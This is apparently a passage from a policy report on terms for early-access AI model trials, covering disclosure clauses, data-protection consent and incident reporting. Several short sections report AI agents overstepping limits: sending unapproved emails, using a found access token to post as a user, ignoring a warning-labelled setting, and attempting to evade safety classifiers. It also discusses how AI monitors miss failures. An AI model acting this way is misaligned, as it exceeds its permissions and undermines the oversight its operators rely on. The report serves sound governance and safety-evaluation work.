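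The change did not satisfy everyone. The Next Web noted that 40 to 50 organisations would still see the model's findings before anyone else. A month earlier, Schneier on Security's *Mythos Sets the World on Edge* (2026) had objected that a private company was deciding which critical infrastructure to defend first. Freer sharing does not change who makes that decision. Zhang asked how anyone could know which other organisations had the same vulnerabilities, and called the partners' discretion "a major gray area". Jacob Warner of the security firm Xcape welcomed the change but expected more AI-generated reports than teams could sort by hand.

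The partner's discretion over what to disclose is probably the most serious weakness for anyone who wants safety evidence from a trial. A partner may warn others but does not have to, and a company with a reputation to protect will often prefer to say nothing.

The American government has since set up a clearinghouse that could help with Zhang's first question. *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley, describes the clearinghouse, Gold Eagle, which handles vulnerabilities that advanced AI models find and which the Treasury helps manage. Lawmakers from both parties had asked the Office of the National Cyber Director to identify confidentiality rules and other legal barriers to sharing, according to MeriTalk's *Lawmakers Plead for AI Vulnerability Disclosure Plan*. A company can report to a clearinghouse without knowing who else is exposed, but only if its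 contract with the developer allows the report.

### What standard beta contracts allow

Most business testers will not get a special agreement like Glasswing's. They accept the developer's standard terms, and these vary a great deal.

Amazon's cloud division, AWS, sets very strict terms for beta testers. Its service terms (AWS, 2026) make all information about a beta service confidential, including the fact that it exists. Amazon owns whatever the tester reports about the service's performance and features, and the tester may use those observations only for its own internal evaluation. Read literally, these terms would prevent one insurer from telling another that an agent in beta sends mail without approval. Amazon is much more liberal about its finished services. Customers may publish benchmarks of them if they include everything needed to replicate the test and accept that Amazon may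 test their products in return.

The beta section of OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026), in the version dated November 13, covers alpha, preview, early access and beta services but deals almost entirely with liability. It has no rules on secrecy, publication or feedback, so the customer has to look for them in the main contract. In the May 2025 version of that contract, OpenAI and the customer promise to protect each other's confidential information, and neither may make a public statement about their relationship without the other's written permission. The confidentiality clause doesn't mention betas, so a tester who wants to publish a failure has to work out whether its own observation counts as OpenAI's confidential information. A wrong guess could be expensive, because the contract's usual exclusion of indirect damages, such as lost profits, doesn't apply to breaches of confidentiality,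 and a cautious lawyer would probably advise the tester not to publish.

The same contract forbids customers from bypassing safety measures. This is a sensible general rule, but an employee who accidentally finds a way around a filter may breach the contract by repeating it to confirm the finding.

OpenAI wrote its *Early Access Terms* (2024) for safety researchers invited to try forthcoming models such as o3-mini, rather than for business customers. Researchers could use the models only for safety research. They did not have to give feedback, but OpenAI could use any they gave without restriction. OpenAI could also review their prompts and the model's replies to enforce the terms. Such review is a poor precedent for a business trial, because a researcher's prompts may be mostly invented tests, while an insurer's contain real people's claims.

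| | Amazon, beta services | OpenAI, business customers | OpenAI, safety researchers (2024) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secrecy of the beta | Even its existence is confidential | No special rule for betas; general confidentiality and publicity clauses apply | No special rule; OpenAI's business terms apply |
| Publication of test results | Tester may use observations only for internal evaluation | No special rule for betas | No special rule |
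| Use of feedback | Amazon owns it | OpenAI may use it freely | Optional; OpenAI may use it freely |
| Access to prompts | No special right for betas; Amazon may request material related to the customer's content to check compliance | OpenAI may use content to provide the service, obey the law, enforce its policies and prevent abuse | OpenAI may review prompts and replies to enforce the terms |

OpenAI's business contract also bars OpenAI from using customers' content to improve its services unless they explicitly agree. An earlier version of OpenAI's *Service Terms* allowed this use for content that customers submitted to betas, but the 2026 version does not. Testers should therefore keep a copy of the terms in force when they signed.

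Amazon's and OpenAI's business terms both allow disclosures that the law requires. Neither confidentiality clause makes an exception for voluntarily warning someone at risk, so a tester who wants that right has to negotiate it.

### Coordinated disclosure of software flaws

The security industry has long used coordinated disclosure as a compromise between keeping flaws secret and warning people about them. Whoever finds a flaw reports it privately to the software's maintainers, who write a patch, and the finder publishes the flaw after a fixed period. In its May update on Glasswing, Anthropic gives the usual period as 90 days from discovery or, if a patch is ready sooner, about 45 days from the patch. It also reports that serious flaws found by its model take two weeks to patch on average, so publication would typically follow about 59 days after discovery.

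The 45 days give users time to install the update, which they need because a patch shows skilled attackers what was wrong with the old version while many people are still running it. The 90-day limit puts pressure on maintainers who might otherwise put off the repair indefinitely. It can also cause disputes. In 2015, according to Tech Brew, Google kept to its deadline and published a flaw that Microsoft had not yet patched, and Microsoft accused it of wanting a "gotcha" moment.

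Slow repairs under Glasswing have strained this system. By May 22, Anthropic estimated that it had reported 530 serious vulnerabilities to open-source maintainers and that 75 of those had been patched. It had confirmed another 827 that it had not yet reported. If the 90 days run from discovery, a maintainer may lose several weeks before hearing of the problem. A contract should therefore specify when the period begins, and the day the maintainer receives a usable report seems fairest.

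The figures also show that a contract allowing more disclosure does little by itself to make findings public. Four days after confirming that partners could share their findings, Anthropic still published only totals and a few examples, because full details would have put users at risk.

### Why a model's misbehaviour is harder to fit in

Coordinated disclosure assumes that somebody can repair the flaw and show that the repair works. In ordinary software, a programmer can usually replace the faulty lines and show that the old attack fails. When an AI agent sends unapproved email in one run out of twenty, the developer has no faulty lines to replace but can retrain the model, perhaps reducing the rate to one in two thousand. The tester may not accept that as a repair, so the two sides would have to agree in advance on a test and a passing score.

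The usual waiting periods are also wrong for a model. A tester who reports a fault a week before general release and then waits 90 days will be silent for the first 83 days of public use, when new customers most need to know. The 45 days after a patch serve little purpose if the developer runs the model on its own servers and can replace it for everyone at once. They matter mainly for customers who have chosen to stay on an older version.

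Secrecy also protects fewer people. Criminals gain little from learning that an agent sometimes sends mail without approval, but a business that learns this can remove the agent's permission right away. The main exception is a method for bypassing a model's safeguards. Anyone can copy it, it may work on other developers' models, and the people it endangers can do very little to protect themselves. Such a method should be treated much more like a software flaw.

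Finally, experts may disagree completely about how serious a weakness is, as they did in June 2026 over one in Anthropic's new model, Fable 5. Amazon told the US government about the weakness. The Spokesman-Review's *How Anthropic lost the White House's trust — and then its flagship product* reports that officials were already unhappy about how widely Anthropic had shared its restricted models. The government imposed export controls, and Anthropic withdrew the model three days after its release.

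Several security leaders thought this was an overreaction. In Axios' *Cyber leaders defend Anthropic's banned model* (2026), the security expert Alex Stamos argued that Fable could not simply search a huge program for all its flaws, and that only Anthropic's restricted models could turn the kind of output at issue into fully autonomous attacks. Anthropic then began drafting a common standard with the White House, according to a Politico report cited in International Business Times UK's *Reporters Debunk Anthropic Mythos NSA Breach Claims*. The standard would score how far a bypass went, which abilities it opened up and whether it had real operational effects.

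Developers could cite this case against giving testers a broad right to warn people, since a single report to the authorities can take a product off the market. But a contract that barred testers from making such reports would be far worse, because the developer would be the only judge of its own model's dangers. Agreeing on a severity scale before the trial would help both sides. Until a common standard exists, even a rough scale would be useful, such as one with separate levels for failures that waste time, cost money or could injure somebody.

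### A worked set of terms

The terms below would suit an ordinary business trial like the insurer's, though the periods are judgement calls. A trial of a model with dangerous abilities would need stricter terms.

| Information | Who must keep it secret | Until when |
|---|---|---|
| The model's existence, price and launch date | Tester | The developer announces them, or one year after the trial |
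| The tester's participation | Developer | The tester agrees to disclosure |
| The tester's code, clients and session records | Developer | No end date |
| Results on the quality of the model's work | Tester | General release, or one year after the trial |
| Harmful or unauthorised behaviour by the model | Developer and tester | General release, or 90 days after the report to the developer, whichever comes first |
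| Working methods for bypassing safeguards | Developer and tester | The developer shows that the method no longer works; a referee reviews the case every 90 days |
| Flaws found in other people's software | Developer and tester | 90 days after the maintainer receives the report, or about 45 days after an earlier patch |

If the model is still secret after 90 days, the tester can describe its behaviour without naming it. Anyone who publishes a result should state the model version, the safeguard settings and the agent's permissions, much as Amazon requires for benchmarks of its finished services. The developer can then reply that it has since fixed the fault.

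These periods never apply to warnings. The tester may always warn anyone whom the model has harmed or may soon harm, the maintainers of faulty software, regulators and the police, and other firms it knows are using the same feature. It may also consult its own lawyers and insurers. When the tester gives a warning, it informs the developer at the same time but does not need permission. The warning should contain what the recipient needs for protection and leave out any method of attack. If nobody has confirmed the problem, the tester should say so in the warning.

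Within two working days of receiving a serious report, the developer must also alert every other tester whose set-up could produce the same failure, without naming the firm that reported it. This deals with both of Zhang's objections, at least inside the trial, because the developer knows who is using the agent and the warning no longer depends on one company's discretion.

Under these terms, the insurer could explain the unapproved email to the customer on the day it found it and report it to the developer that afternoon. By the end of the second working day, the other firms whose agents can send mail would know to check their sent folders. If the developer released the model three weeks later, the insurer could publish an account of the failure that day, with or without naming itself.

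Disputes about warnings need a faster procedure than disputes about money. OpenAI's business contract allows sixty days for an informal settlement before binding arbitration, which is tolerable when the dispute is over an invoice. For warnings, the two sides should appoint an independent referee before the trial starts, preferably an engineer with experience of security reports, and share the cost. The referee has two working days to decide whether a disputed detail would help attackers more than the people at risk. Meanwhile, the warning goes out without that detail. The referee also decides whether a repair has passed the agreed test. Claims for money can still go to arbitration.

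The contract should also let testers repeat an accidental bypass a few times to confirm it. The developer should promise not to sue a tester or cut off its access over a warning given in good faith, even if the warning turns out to be wrong. Most warnings under these terms would reach only a few firms and would carry a note that nobody had confirmed the problem, which should ease a developer's reasonable worry that a false alarm just before launch will drive away customers. Retaliation after the trial is a harder problem, because a developer can always omit a firm that criticized it from the next list of testers without giving a reason, and hardly any contract could prevent that.

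## Obtaining consent for the use of business data

In the invented trial, the insurer and the developer can agree on confidentiality in the contract they both sign. The customer with the burst pipe did not sign it, but the session record that the insurer wants to report contains her name, address and policy number. The record also shows the working habits of the claims handler who supervised the agent. A firm's permission to use such data does not establish that the firm had the right to give it.

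Developers leave it to the firm to obtain consent. Anthropic's *Service Specific Terms* make customers on its Team and Enterprise plans responsible for giving their users any notices and obtaining any consents the law requires. OpenAI treats a firm that shares data as having confirmed that it has the necessary permissions, according to OpenAI's *Sharing feedback, evaluation and fine-tuning data, and API inputs and outputs*. In a beta the firm also carries most of the financial risk, since Anthropic limits its liability for beta services to the lesser of $1,000 and the customer's fees for the past 12 months.

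### Employees, customers and outsiders

Employees are the easiest to inform, because the firm can tell them before the trial starts what the tool records, how long the developer keeps it and who may read it. But it is harder for them to refuse. Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's privacy law, consent must be freely given (Article 4(11)), and few people feel free to turn down their employer. European employers therefore often rely on their "legitimate interests" instead (Article 6(1)(f)), which leaves employees a right to object (Article 21) but doesn't require anyone to ask them first. A decent trial goes further by using volunteers, letting anyone do the same work without the model, and keeping session records out of staff appraisals. Keeping the records out of appraisals also protects the evidence, because a handler who overlooked a bad draft will hesitate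 to report it if her manager may hold the report against her.

Customers usually learn about the trial from a privacy notice, which must name the recipients of their data or at least the kinds of recipient (Article 13). A customer dealing with a leaking ceiling is unlikely to read it. The insurer can add a sentence to its letters about the claim and offer a human handler to anyone who objects, but this is a real choice only if the human handler is just as quick. If a customer later asks for deletion, the insurer and the developer can delete stored copies of the conversation, but they can't reliably remove it from a model that has already been trained on it.

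Outsiders have the least say. They include the plumber who gets an order from the agent, the neighbour mentioned in a claim, and the stranger who receives somebody else's email. The insurer often can't identify them before the agent contacts them. Article 14 of the GDPR requires a firm that gets someone's personal data from another source to inform that person, normally within a month, unless this would take disproportionate effort. Article 50 of the EU's AI Act also requires providers to design AI systems so that people who deal with them directly know they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious. Outsiders usually get this information only after the agent has acted, so they depend on precautions in the trial itself. The agent should need approval before it contacts anyone new, its messages should include a phone number for a human, and the firm should be able to cancel its orders. It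 would also be fair to leave outsiders' messages out of any data shared for training.

### The default terms for business accounts

The largest developers have similar policies on training with customer data. Since March 2023, OpenAI has not trained on data from its API, the interface through which firms connect their own software to a model, unless the customer opts in. Anthropic's *Data usage* and Google's *Gemini API Additional Terms of Service* set the same default for commercial and paid use, and Microsoft applies it to the models it hosts directly on Azure, its cloud service. The developers differ more in how long they keep prompts and who may read them. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* (2026) describes the review of its most capable models, and Google has described its own checks on Vertex AI, its cloud platform for models.

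| | Training by default | Storage for abuse monitoring | Human review |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, API | No | Up to 30 days | None for approved zero-retention customers, apart from images flagged as possible child abuse; exceptions for some models |
| Anthropic, commercial accounts | No | 30 days as standard | For the most capable models, a few approved reviewers, mainly for flagged content, with every access logged |
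| Google, paid API | No | A limited period | On Vertex AI, authorised employees may assess flagged prompts |
| Microsoft, Azure-hosted models | No | Samples of suspicious use; no fixed period given | Authorised employees, for flagged content or patterns |

Free accounts can have very different terms. Under Google's *Gemini API Additional Terms of Service* (2024), human reviewers could read unpaid prompts and replies, and Google could use them to develop its products, though the paid terms covered users in Europe even when they didn't pay. An employee who tries a beta on a free account before the contract is ready may therefore give the provider data that the contract would have protected.

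Firms with sensitive data often ask for zero data retention, under which the developer stores neither prompts nor replies after processing them. This is good for privacy, but it means the developer has no record to examine when a session goes wrong. A tester on these terms has to keep its own session records for the test to produce any evidence.

In June 2026 Anthropic withdrew this option for Claude Mythos 5 and its more heavily safeguarded sibling, Claude Fable 5. It argued that some misuse becomes visible only across many requests, for example when an attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of one prompt. Regulated firms objected. According to *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* (Willing, 2026), Anthropic changed course after talks with more than 100 enterprise customers. Under Anthropic's *Covered Models*, eligible customers can get temporary zero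 retention for their internal use of the Fable models, until they can keep the monitoring data in their own cloud storage. Despite the headline, the offer doesn't mention the Mythos models, which only approved partners can use. Firms in a limited release thus seem to have less control over their data than ordinary Fable customers.

OpenAI has tried to avoid the conflict by introducing Private Safety Processing, which it announced in *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026). Automated systems look for patterns across a customer's sessions and send OpenAI the category and severity of a risk, but not the content. The customer sees the full alert and decides whether to share more. OpenAI could learn from such an alert that an agent had kept working after its user told it to stop, but it would learn what the agent did only if the customer chose to report it. OpenAI still reserves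 the right to withdraw zero data retention from specific customers for specific models, with written notice.

### Whether "preview" changes anything

According to Microsoft, "preview" describes how ready a model is for release and does not by itself describe how the model handles data. The data terms depend on who runs the model. If Microsoft hosts it, or another company provides it as Microsoft's subprocessor, Microsoft's usual data protection terms apply. If the other company is an independent processor, its own terms may apply, and it may store prompts outside the customer's region. Anthropic was an independent processor for Claude Fable 5, a preview model in Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant in Microsoft's office software. Microsoft left the model off by default, and a customer who turned it on accepted Anthropic's terms and retention period. For Azure, Microsoft warns that previews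 may have different privacy practices, including different abuse monitoring.

Anthropic's beta clause covers reliability and liability and adds no rule about data. Google's *Additional Terms for Generative AI Preview Products* are much stricter. They limit previews to testing and forbid customers to disclose the output to third parties without Google's written permission. Google exempts a long list of models, including Gemini 3 Pro, when customers use them on its enterprise agent platform. With a preview model that is not exempt, the insurer couldn't send model-written emails to its own customers. This would protect them better than any privacy notice, but it would also rule out most ordinary work. If the agent sent an email without approval, the insurer might have broken its contract and would have a good reason not to report the incident.

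### Abuse monitoring, debugging, evaluation and training

A clause that lets the developer use data "to improve its services" can cover very different activities. The developer might monitor sessions for abuse by the customer or by someone who has stolen the customer's login, or debug a session that failed. It might also turn a session into an evaluation that it may run for years, or use the data for training, which changes the model.

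OpenAI's settings for voluntary sharing combine evaluation and training. An account owner who turns on sharing allows OpenAI to use the data for studying usage, measuring quality, and future evaluation and training. A firm cannot choose to contribute a test while keeping its work out of a training set. The GDPR favours separate choices, as its Recital 43 presumes that consent is not free if people cannot agree separately to different uses where separate consent would be appropriate. There is also a technical reason to separate evaluation from training. A model that has trained on a failed session may have learned the right answer to that case, which makes the session a poor test of whether the model still has the fault.

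Anthropic already separates permission to review data from permission to train on it in Claude Code, which sometimes asks users to rate a session. The rating does not include the transcript. Claude Code also asks separately whether Anthropic may look at the session. If the user agrees, Anthropic keeps the transcript for up to six months and may not train on it.

A trial contract could apply the same idea to all four uses. The periods below are suggestions for an ordinary business trial.

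| Use | What the developer receives | How long it keeps it | If the firm refuses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abuse monitoring | All sessions, checked automatically; staff read only flagged ones | 30 days | The firm joins only if it can keep the data in its own storage |
| Debugging | The failed session, model version and settings | Until staff explain the fault, and six months at most | The firm stays in the trial and describes failures in words |
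| Evaluation | A rebuilt case with invented people and companies | As long as the test is useful | The firm stays in the trial |
| Training | Only sessions that the firm selects | Stored copies for an agreed period; the effect on the model is permanent | The firm stays in the trial |

### Programmes that invite firms to share

Anthropic's Development Partner Program is the simplest current arrangement. According to *About the Development Partner Program*, an administrator can enrol an organisation with one click. Anthropic may then train on the organisation's Claude Code sessions and keep them for up to two years. Anthropic informs every member of the organisation, but the setting applies to all of them, so an employee who objects can only stop using Claude Code or try to persuade the administrator to leave the program. If the organisation leaves, Anthropic still keeps the data it has already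 collected for up to two years. Organisations with zero data retention cannot join.

That page limits sharing to Claude Code sessions that reach Anthropic through its own API. The contract is broader and covers data the customer submits to Anthropic's services in general. A careful firm would ask Anthropic to put the narrower promise in writing.

The programme's current description mentions no payment. In 2025 Anthropic gave participants a discount on tokens, the units of text by which AI developers charge, but that offer ended on July 31. Firms that take part today can hope for a model that handles work like theirs better, but every competitor who uses Claude would get the same improvement.

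OpenAI still gives eligible organisations free tokens for sharing their prompts and replies, up to 1 million a day on its larger models and 10 million on its smaller ones, or a quarter of that on a lower usage tier. The offer is badly suited to collecting safety evidence from a beta because it excludes tool use, and so rewards ordinary chats rather than the agent sessions in which something can go wrong. It also excludes models newer than GPT-5.6, although OpenAI already sells GPT-6 models. Enterprise customers cannot share prompts and replies in this way. OpenAI also asks firms to leave out anything sensitive, confidential or proprietary, which is very hard to guarantee when a single setting shares all of a project's traffic.

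Firms that share their evaluations with OpenAI can run up to seven a week for free. This offer may end soon, since OpenAI's *Working with evals* gives November 30, 2026 as the closing date for the evaluation platform.

### What a feedback button sends

Reporting one bad answer usually means sending the whole conversation. When a business user clicks thumbs up or thumbs down, Anthropic stores the entire conversation for up to five years and may use it for research and training, according to Anthropic's *Is my data used for model training?*. Anthropic first separates the feedback from the user's and customer's account numbers. The stored conversation excludes files from connected services such as Google Drive unless someone has copied their text into it. The `/feedback` command in Claude Code sends the full history, including code, which Anthropic also keeps for five years. In OpenAI's Playground,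 its test page for developers, a user who clicks thumbs down can choose to send the conversation up to that point, with any uploaded files, if an account owner has enabled feedback.

Anthropic (2026) lists feedback and bug reports like these among the possible sources of training data for Claude Sonnet 5.5. An employee of a firm that has refused training may therefore give the developer permission to train on a conversation by clicking a feedback button. Owners of Anthropic's Team and Enterprise plans can switch these buttons off. During a trial, this is sensible only if the firm provides another reporting channel, because the buttons are the easiest way to report a failure.

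### Controllers and processors under the GDPR

The GDPR assigns duties according to who makes the decisions. A controller decides why and how to use personal data (Article 4(7)). A processor handles the data on the controller's behalf (Article 4(8)), under a contract that limits it to the controller's documented instructions (Article 28(3)).

In the email trial, the insurer is the controller and the developer is its processor. If the developer also uses the records to train its next model, it becomes a controller for that use, because the purpose is its own. It needs its own legal basis under Article 6, and the insurer needs one for handing the records over. If the insurer collected the data to settle claims, it also has to consider whether training is compatible with that purpose (Article 6(4)). An administrator can't meet these requirements by clicking "Join", because consent under the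 GDPR has to come from the person the data describes.

Submitting feedback can change the parties' data protection roles without anyone noticing. Google's 2024 terms treated Google as a processor for prompts in paid services but put feedback under terms between two controllers. Its *Gemini Enterprise* terms likewise count feedback as service data, separate from the customer's content. An employee who pastes a claims file into a feedback form may therefore move the file from stricter terms to looser ones.

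Safety monitoring is harder to classify. When customers reach Anthropic's most capable models through a cloud platform, Anthropic's terms describe the retained data as data it processes on the customer's behalf. This is plausible when the monitoring catches someone using a stolen account, but less convincing when the suspect is the customer, who presumably did not instruct Anthropic to investigate them.

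The GDPR protects personal data, not trade secrets as such, and it permits storage for a defined purpose and no longer than that purpose requires (Article 5(1)). Willing therefore goes too far in writing that storing proprietary data violates the GDPR's requirements. A 30-day log can be lawful, but the firm must be able to justify it and must tell people about it.

### When the AI Act requires consent to a test

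The AI Act has separate consent rules for some trials. Article 60 allows providers to test high-risk AI systems in real-world conditions before putting them on the market. The national market surveillance authority must approve the testing plan. If it doesn't respond within 30 days, the plan counts as approved unless national law rules this out. The provider must also register the test, limit it to six months, which can be extended once by up to six more, and be able to reverse or disregard the system's decisions. Participants can withdraw at any time without giving a reason and demand that their personal data be deleted.

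Article 61 lists what participants must know before they agree: the purpose and length of the test, any inconvenience it may cause, their right to refuse or withdraw, how to ask for a decision to be reversed, the test's identification number, and how to contact the provider. The provider must date and document each consent and give the participant a copy. Article 60 makes an exception for some law enforcement tests in which asking for consent would prevent the system from being tested.

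Article 60 originally covered the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as screening job applicants, assessing people's creditworthiness, and setting prices for life and health insurance. In its proposal for the 2026 amendments, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, the European Commission proposed extending the article to AI in products such as medical devices and machinery, so anyone testing such a product should check the final wording. The amendments entered into force in July and postponed the main duties for Annex III systems to December 2027, as The National Law Review reported that month. Articles 60 and 61 are in a different chapter from those duties, so a provider shouldn't assume that these articles were postponed too.

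An ordinary business beta falls outside these articles because uses such as drafting emails about burst pipes or fixing code are not high-risk. If the insurer used the same agent to set health insurance prices, the use would be high-risk, and the insurer might count as the provider because it had given a general model a high-risk purpose (Article 25). Even then, Article 60 covers only temporary testing to check whether the system meets the Act's requirements (Article 3(57)). A developer that sells firms continuing access in a limited release has probably already put its product on the market and could not use Article 60 to avoid the full rules.

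The list in Article 61 would still make a good information sheet for any trial that affects customers, since it fits on one page and takes little work to prepare.

### What de-identification leaves in

De-identification removes names, account links and other details that identify a person or company. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Releases Privacy Filter Model to Redact Personal Data* (2026) describes one tool for this, a model that finds items such as names and bank account numbers in text. Other measures remove less. For example, when Claude Code users share a transcript after a survey, Anthropic removes access keys in known formats but uploads source code and file contents unchanged.

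Under the GDPR, replacing names with codes is only pseudonymisation (Article 4(5)), and the data remain personal for anyone who can link the codes back to people. In *EDPS v SRB* (2025), the EU's Court of Justice accepted that the same data may not be personal for a recipient who has no reasonable way to make that link. It also held that the organisation collecting the data must still tell people about such recipients. Coded records may be easier for a developer to handle, but the insurer must mention the developer in its privacy notice.

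Removing names and account numbers from a record can leave company secrets in it, because secrets have no fixed form. The instruction "Pay burst-pipe claims under £2,000 without an inspection" contains no name or account number, but it would be useful to a fraudster. The same goes for a pricing formula or the plan for an unannounced product. The secret may also be in the model's reply, for instance if the agent has summarised a confidential merger in its own words. An automatic filter can catch some secrets if somebody specifies what to look for, but only people who know the business can say what a competitor would find valuable. The firm therefore has to check records for secrets before sharing them, which takes much longer than removing names.

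### A hospital supplier reports a failure

Suppose a European company supplies hospitals with liquid feed for patients who go home with a feeding tube. In an early access trial, an AI agent prepares the company's delivery orders. Two of the patients are infant twins with the same surname, birth date and address, and one has a severe milk allergy. The agent mixes up their records and orders a milk-based feed for the twin with the allergy. A pharmacist notices the error before the delivery leaves.

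The hospital is the controller, the supplier is its processor, and the developer is a further processor that the hospital must have authorised (Article 28(2)), so the supplier can't decide alone to send the record. Health data also need one of the exceptions in Article 9, such as explicit consent, which here would have to come from the parents. A written instruction from the hospital is probably enough if the developer only investigates the fault for the supplier, but using the record to train the developer's own models would need much more than that.

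| Option | What the supplier needs first | What it costs in evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Send the whole conversation through the feedback button | The hospital's agreement and a legal basis for the developer's own uses | Almost nothing, but the developer may keep it for years and train on it |
| Send the original record for debugging only | A written instruction from the hospital | Time; the developer may have replaced the checkpoint by then |
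| Remove names, dates and addresses | A check that nobody can still recognise the family | The shared details, which probably caused the mix-up |
| Replace the twins with invented twins throughout the record | The same check | Little, but the developer has to trust the supplier's editing |
| Rebuild the case with invented patients and run it again | Nothing, if no real details remain | The failure may not recur, and a rerun doesn't prove what happened originally |
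| Describe the failure in words | Care not to identify the family | The developer can't tell whether the model or the supplier's software was at fault |

Standard redaction is most damaging in this case because the details that identify the twins are the same ones that confused the agent. An American supplier would have the same trouble. The safe-harbour method under HIPAA, the American health privacy law, requires removing 18 kinds of identifier, including names and birth dates, of which at most the year can stay. The supplier would also need a health-data contract with the developer, and would have to ask whether it covers the reporting channel, because such contracts don't cover everything. Anthropic's, for example, covers Claude Code in only two configurations.

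Rebuilding the case avoids most of the legal work but can take many attempts. If the agent confuses such patients in one run in 20, the supplier needs 59 runs for a 95% chance of seeing the failure. If it confuses them in one run in 200, the supplier needs about 600.

The supplier should therefore send the developer a description in words the same day, so that the developer can warn other testers whose agents handle patients' records. It should also tell the hospital at once, lock the original record in its own system, and exempt it from the usual deletion schedule. Then it can rebuild the case with invented twins. If the failure recurs, the developer gets a repeatable example and no patient data have to leave the supplier. If it doesn't, the supplier can ask the hospital for permission to send the original for debugging only. The hospital's lawyers may need several weeks to review the request,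 so the supplier should ask the developer on the first day to keep the checkpoint available.

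## Collecting reports and checking them

A developer learns of a failure from a person who noticed it or from software that recorded it. The insurer found out about the unapproved email from a customer's phone call, although the session log already contained the evidence. A trial therefore needs both a way for people to report problems and records that don't depend on anyone noticing them. Someone then has to check the reports and records, which can take much longer than collecting them.

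### Reporting channels and what each one misses

Free-text messages suit problems that nobody foresaw, because writers don't have to fit the event into a category. But they often leave out the model version or the agent's permissions, and two people may describe the same fault so differently that nobody connects their reports.

A shared chat channel is faster, since the developer's engineer can ask a question while the tester still has the session open. However, few people will admit in front of their colleagues that they approved a bad email, and a tester with doubts may keep quiet after reading three enthusiastic posts. Messages scroll out of sight, so someone has to copy each problem into a permanent list. Each firm needs its own channel, because a single channel for all firms would show every tester who else was taking part.

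Reports made on a structured form are easy to compare and count because they all cover the same questions. But the form has no question about a kind of failure its designer never imagined, and busy people abandon long forms. A sensible compromise is a form that starts with an open question and leaves the technical details to the colleague who runs the trial.

Interviews reveal problems that users don't think are worth reporting. A claims handler who deletes the last paragraph of every draft won't file a report about it, but she will probably mention it if an interviewer asks what she changes before approving an email. The interviewer should also ask which tasks people have stopped giving the agent, and talk to those who have stopped using it altogether. Interviews are slow and depend on memory, so it helps to have the session logs at hand.

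Logs contain failures that nobody noticed, and reviewers can use them to settle arguments about what the agent did. They don't show what the user wanted or what happened after a message left the firm. An automated monitor, usually another AI model, can read far more sessions than people can, but it raises false alarms and misses any harm that depends on facts outside the logs.

A trial of a few weeks could reasonably combine a chat channel and a short form for each firm, one round of interviews about halfway through, and logging that starts on the first day.

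### What a usable report contains

The insurer's report might look like this:

| Field | The insurer's entry |
|---|---|
| Model version and safeguards | Name of the checkpoint; standard filters on; date and time |
| Instructions | The full text, including the order to wait for approval |
| Tools and permissions | The agent can read claims, write drafts and send mail |
| What happened | The agent sent a draft that nobody had approved, promising to pay for a burst pipe |
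| Harm done or avoided | The customer has a written promise that the insurer may have to keep |
| Recurrence | No second case in the sent folder so far |
| Amount of use | 1,400 drafts by six handlers in four weeks |

An incident from Anthropic's internal use of Opus 4.6 shows how leaving out a detail can mislead readers. The model had no tool for searching the company's knowledge base. According to Anthropic, it found a user's access token for Slack, a workplace chat service, on the computer where it was running, and used it to post a question to a bot in a public channel from that user's account. Staff had deliberately given the model broad permissions on that computer. Without this detail, a reader might think the model had bypassed a barrier, when it had misused access it already had.

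In the other incident, the model used a feature of an internal tool in an unsupported way. This required setting a variable whose name included a warning that anyone who used it for something else would be fired. A report that the agent "used an unsupported feature" would have been true but omitted the warning that the model ignored. Reports should therefore quote exact names and messages wherever confidentiality allows.

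The harm field should also cover harm that somebody prevented. The report about the twin with the milk allergy, for example, should explain how the pharmacist caught the error, because other customers may have no pharmacist checking their orders.

### Why a count of reports gives no rate

Suppose a travel agency reports 12 wrong bookings in 6,000 trial sessions and a hotel chain reports three in 300. The hotel chain has the higher failure rate, 1% compared with 0.2%, even though it reported fewer wrong bookings.

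The right unit depends on the failure. If only 60 of the hotel chain's 300 sessions involved a booking, the agent failed in 5% of the sessions where it could have made this mistake. The developer can usually count sessions itself, but it may need the firm to count bookings or emails. Even with the right unit, the rate is a minimum, since people don't report every failure.

Published rates need the same care. In its summary of tests on Claude Opus 5, Anthropic reports that monitoring of internal use caught occasional attempts to get around safety classifiers or network restrictions, and rarer attempts to get into a service without permission. Anthropic puts the frequency of such attempts below 0.01% of the completions it monitored. A completion is a single response from the model, and an agent may produce hundreds in one session. If the rate were exactly 0.01%, each session had 200 completions,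 and the attempts were scattered at random, about 2% of sessions would contain an attempt. The rate per session would be much more useful to a customer deciding whether to let the agent work unattended.

### How many automated flags are false

Suppose an agent fails in 50 of 50,000 sessions, or 0.1%. A monitor that catches 90% of failures will find 45 of them. If it also wrongly flags 1% of the other 49,950 sessions, it will raise about 500 false alarms. Only about one flag in twelve is a real failure, and a person who needs ten minutes for each flag will spend about 90 hours reviewing them all.

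| Monitoring arrangement | Failures found, out of 50 | False alarms | Share of flags that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every session | 45 | about 500 | 8% |
| A random 10% of sessions | 4 or 5 | about 50 | 8% |
| Every session, with wrong flags on only 0.1% | 45 | about 50 | 47% |
| Every session, then a second check that keeps 90% of real flags and removes 95% of false ones | about 40 | about 25 | 62% |

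Sampling reduces the work but misses most of the failures. Adding a second check is usually better, though the last row holds only if the two checks make different mistakes. For Opus 4.6, Anthropic used Claude Opus 4.5 as the monitor and Claude Sonnet 4.5 to help analyse what it flagged. Two models from the same developer may well make some of the same mistakes.

It is hard to measure how many failures a monitor misses. In the first row, five failures remain among roughly 49,500 unflagged sessions, and a person who reads 1,000 of these at random has only about a 10% chance of finding even one. The developer can instead mix staged failures into the sessions the monitor checks and count how many it catches, although staged failures may be easier to spot than real ones. The false-alarm figures have to come from ordinary sessions, where failures are rare. On a test set in which half the sessions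 contained a failure, 99% of the same monitor's flags would be correct, and a developer who quoted that number would lead its staff to expect far fewer false alarms than they would get.

### Users' moods as a signal

A monitor can also look for signs that the user is unhappy. *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) describes how OpenAI used AI models as judges to examine past ChatGPT conversations from users whose settings allowed this. The judges looked for conversations in which the user's mood worsened and considered whether ChatGPT had caused it. Such conversations were about twice as likely to contain violations of the Model Spec, OpenAI's published rules for its models' behaviour.

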